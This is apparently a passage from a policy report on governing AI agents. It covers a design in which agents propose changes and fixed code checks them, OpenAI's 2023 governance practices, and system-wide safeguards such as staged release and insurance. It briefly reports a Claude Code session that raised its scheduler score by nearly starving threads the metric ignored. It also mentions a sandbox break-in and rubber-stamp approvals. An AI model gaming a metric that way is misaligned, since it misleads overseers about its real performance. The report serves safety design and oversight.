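| Agent proposes, code decides | Good fit, because code can measure speed and fairness | Works for moves and bins, but can't tell which file matters | Works for narrow, temporary grants that a person approves |
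| Low-risk tasks only | Trials on machines that nobody depends on | Searching, and sorting copies | Reports on who has access |
| Keep agents out | Loses measured speed gains | Loses the most useful work | Loses little |

No single approach is best for scheduling, files and permissions. Letting agents propose changes that code then checks suits scheduling, and it also suits files if deletions can be undone. For permissions, there is a strong case for limiting agents to read-only reports, provided the reports don't expose private data.

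### How a proposal becomes an action

Suppose a manager asks an agent to give Anna Berg, a new contractor, the access she needs for a tax project. Under the design that Sharma and Shah and Bilal and colleagues favour, the request could go through these steps:

1. The agent looks up the contractor and the project's folders with tools that can only read. The runtime records each result.
2. The agent drafts a proposal to give one account read access to one folder until 31 March. It has no tool that can change permissions.
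3. Fixed code checks that the account and folder exist and that the date is valid.
4. The code applies the company's policy, which might allow temporary read access but never administrator rights.
5. The code tries the change on a copy of the permission table and tests the invariants, which are conditions that must always hold. One might be that no contractor can read the payroll.
6. If the policy requires it, a person approves this exact proposal.
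7. A separate program, which does have the right to change permissions, makes the approved change, checks the result and logs it.

Bilal and colleagues write the decision as a function:

g(a, E, Π, I) ∈ {0, 1}

Here, a is the proposed action, E is the recorded evidence, Π is the policy and I is the set of invariants. The change goes ahead only if the result is 1. If the policy checker or the log fails, Sharma and Shah want the system to refuse changes.

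The design fails if the agent has another route to the same permissions, such as a shell that runs with the manager's rights. It also needs a limit on attempts, because Bilal and colleagues warn that their version of the procedure might never end if the agent could repeat a rejected plan without using up its budget.

Its more serious weakness is that it can't stop a harmful proposal that satisfies every rule. If the company has two contractors called Anna Berg and the agent picks the wrong one, the proposal still passes, because the account exists, the policy allows the grant and no invariant fails. Bilal and colleagues concede that even a sound check guarantees only that a proposal follows the rules the check was given, not that the evidence was current or the rules complete.

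Sysman and colleagues asked a separate Claude Code session to write a scheduler and tested it on four workloads. It scored 3.95 times the Linux default, compared with 3.08 for their own design. On one workload, it had raised its score by nearly stopping a group of threads that the score didn't count. Its lead disappeared on two new workloads. A rule that a new scheduler must preserve a share of background work might have caught the nearly stopped threads, but only if the rule counted them as background work.

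Harm can also build up from steps that are each acceptable. An agent might give a contractor access to one more folder every week until the contractor can read almost everything. Sharma and Shah say that checking actions one at a time can't stop this. Code can catch some cases by testing the combined result, for instance by refusing any change that lets one account both create and approve payments. Where nobody can define the harmful result in advance, the system needs a way to assess patterns of behaviour, and that assessment may be probabilistic too.

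Bilal and colleagues present their procedure as a specification, and none of the studies they reviewed had tested it. The case for the whole design therefore rests more on engineering reasoning than on trials.

### What changed after OpenAI's 2023 proposals

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, set out many of these ideas. It suggested seven practices: testing whether an agent suits its task, restricting its actions and requiring approval for risky ones, giving it cautious defaults, showing users what it does, monitoring it automatically, making it traceable to a person, and keeping the ability to shut it down.

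Some of their warnings have held up. They doubted that existing sandboxes could contain highly capable agents, and the Hugging Face break-in later bore this out. They also feared that approval would become a "rubber stamp", and most testers in Anthropic's experiment let a dangerous command through.

The proposals of 2025 and 2026 rely less on the model's good behaviour than earlier ones did. Shavit and colleagues wanted developers to build agents that treat a graceful shutdown as a primary goal, and they left protection against hijacking outside their seven practices. Prompt injection is now a central concern, and Steinder and Franke argue that safety has to come from the infrastructure. The newer proposals are also more specific. In 2023, the idea for tracing agents was to give each one an identifier, similar to a business registration. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes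 that every message between agents carry a record of where its instructions came from, and that this record be preserved when an agent summarises the message.

Shavit and colleagues suggested little beyond better monitoring for failures that hit many systems at once, but they did explain why such failures are so hard to prepare for. In their example, a company's loan chatbot fails 1% of the time, and a few employees handle those cases. If a shared fault stops the chatbot completely, the employees face 100 times their usual work. The company can't easily justify paying for spare staff because they aren't needed in normal operation.

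### Measures across many systems

**Shared incident reporting** would require vendors and large customers to tell a common body about failures and near misses, so that others could look for the same defect. It would help most with faults that spread or recur over weeks. CrowdStrike's faulty file did its damage too quickly for reporting to help. Companies would have to pay for investigations and might expose themselves to lawsuits, and detailed reports could help attackers. The evidence that reporting would work is indirect. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's teams failed to connect the warning signs. If warnings get lost inside one company, they are even less likely to reach another without a formal channel.

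**Staged release across customers** is up to vendors and model providers, and it limits how many machines receive a faulty update at once. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a procedure in which developers freeze the new version, audit it, run it with limited work and permissions, and make it permanent only if it meets criteria they set in advance. For agents that change records, the paper suggests a shadow mode, in which the new version runs alongside the old one without its changes taking effect. The order of customers also matters, because two hospitals that cover for each other shouldn't receive an update on the same day.

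Staged deployment has moderate drawbacks, since the provider has to run two versions for a while and most customers wait longer for security fixes. The CrowdStrike failure is the best argument for staged deployment, and the company later introduced it for the type of file that caused the failure.

Customers could **limit their dependence** on one model or provider by choosing a second, or regulators of critical services could set limits. The table compares a fleet that uses one model with a fleet split equally between two, assuming that each model has a 1% chance of a disabling fault each year and that the faults are independent.

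| | One model | Two models |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the whole fleet fails | 1% | 0.01% |
| Chance that at least half the fleet fails | 1% | 1.99% |
| Average share of the fleet lost | 1% | 1% |

A second model makes total failure much rarer but partial failure about twice as common. This is a good trade if the working half has enough spare capacity to take over, but a bad one if an attacker needs only one way into the network, because there are now two designs to attack. The owner also has two products to test, configure and patch, and a small security team may manage each one less well. The studies of shared errors suggest the real benefit would be smaller than in the table, particularly for two models from the same developer.

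**Independent testing** can find escalation flaws and shared defects before release. Government institutes or outside firms would do the testing, and developers would have to give them access and time. CAISI, for example, found serious security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. But passing a test is limited evidence of safety. AISI and OpenAI ranked the same two models in opposite orders for staying within scope, and tests of one agent can miss failures that arise when several interact. Reid and colleagues write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They recommend testing in stages that gradually increase the possible harm, starting with simulations. According to Help Net Security, most current benchmarks also don't measure how often agents violate the checks or how completely a rollback works.

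**Liability** gives companies a reason to pay for these measures. Shavit and colleagues argue that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. They also describe how competitors can push each other into adopting unreliable agents, even when every firm would prefer to go slower. Rushing is less attractive if firms have to pay for the damage they cause. Courts and legislators would have to act, and the drawbacks include litigation and fewer small developers. Direct evidence that liability has made agents safer is hard to find.

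**Insurance** spreads the cost of accidents, and insurers can require backups or sandboxes before they offer cover. It works poorly when one fault affects many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $100,000 loss. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the yearly total will nearly always fall between $7 million and $13 million. If they all come from one shared defect, the insurer will pay nothing in most years but owe $1 billion in about one year out of 100. Insurers may respond by capping or excluding such losses, which would leave customers with little or no cover for a system-wide failure.

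Each option does more for some kinds of failure than for others:

| Option | Accidental error | Escalated privilege | Spreading faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild around an agent layer | May recognise mistakes that rules miss, but adds its own | Weak, because agents need broad access | Raises the risk, because every task depends on the layer |
| Agent proposes, code decides | Blocks errors that break a written rule | Strong if no other route exists | Limits each action, but a faulty shared rule affects everyone |
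| Low-risk tasks only | Reduces the harm from each error | Strong if the system enforces the limit | Strong while few other systems depend on the agent |
| Keep agents out of core functions | Protects those functions only | Strong for permissions and the kernel | Protects the parts that everything else needs |
| Shared incident reporting | Helps others avoid known errors | Reveals attacks that could recur elsewhere | Helps with slow faults, but not with sudden ones |
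| Staged release | Catches frequent errors early | Little effect on existing flaws | Strong against bad updates |
| More than one model or provider | Little effect on one machine | Adds designs for attackers to target | Makes total failure rarer and partial failure more common |
| Independent testing | Finds common errors | Finds serious flaws, but can't prove there are none | Limited unless testers run many agents together |
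| Liability and insurance | Reward care and compensate some victims | Reward tighter access | Liability encourages prevention, but insurance may not cover shared losses |
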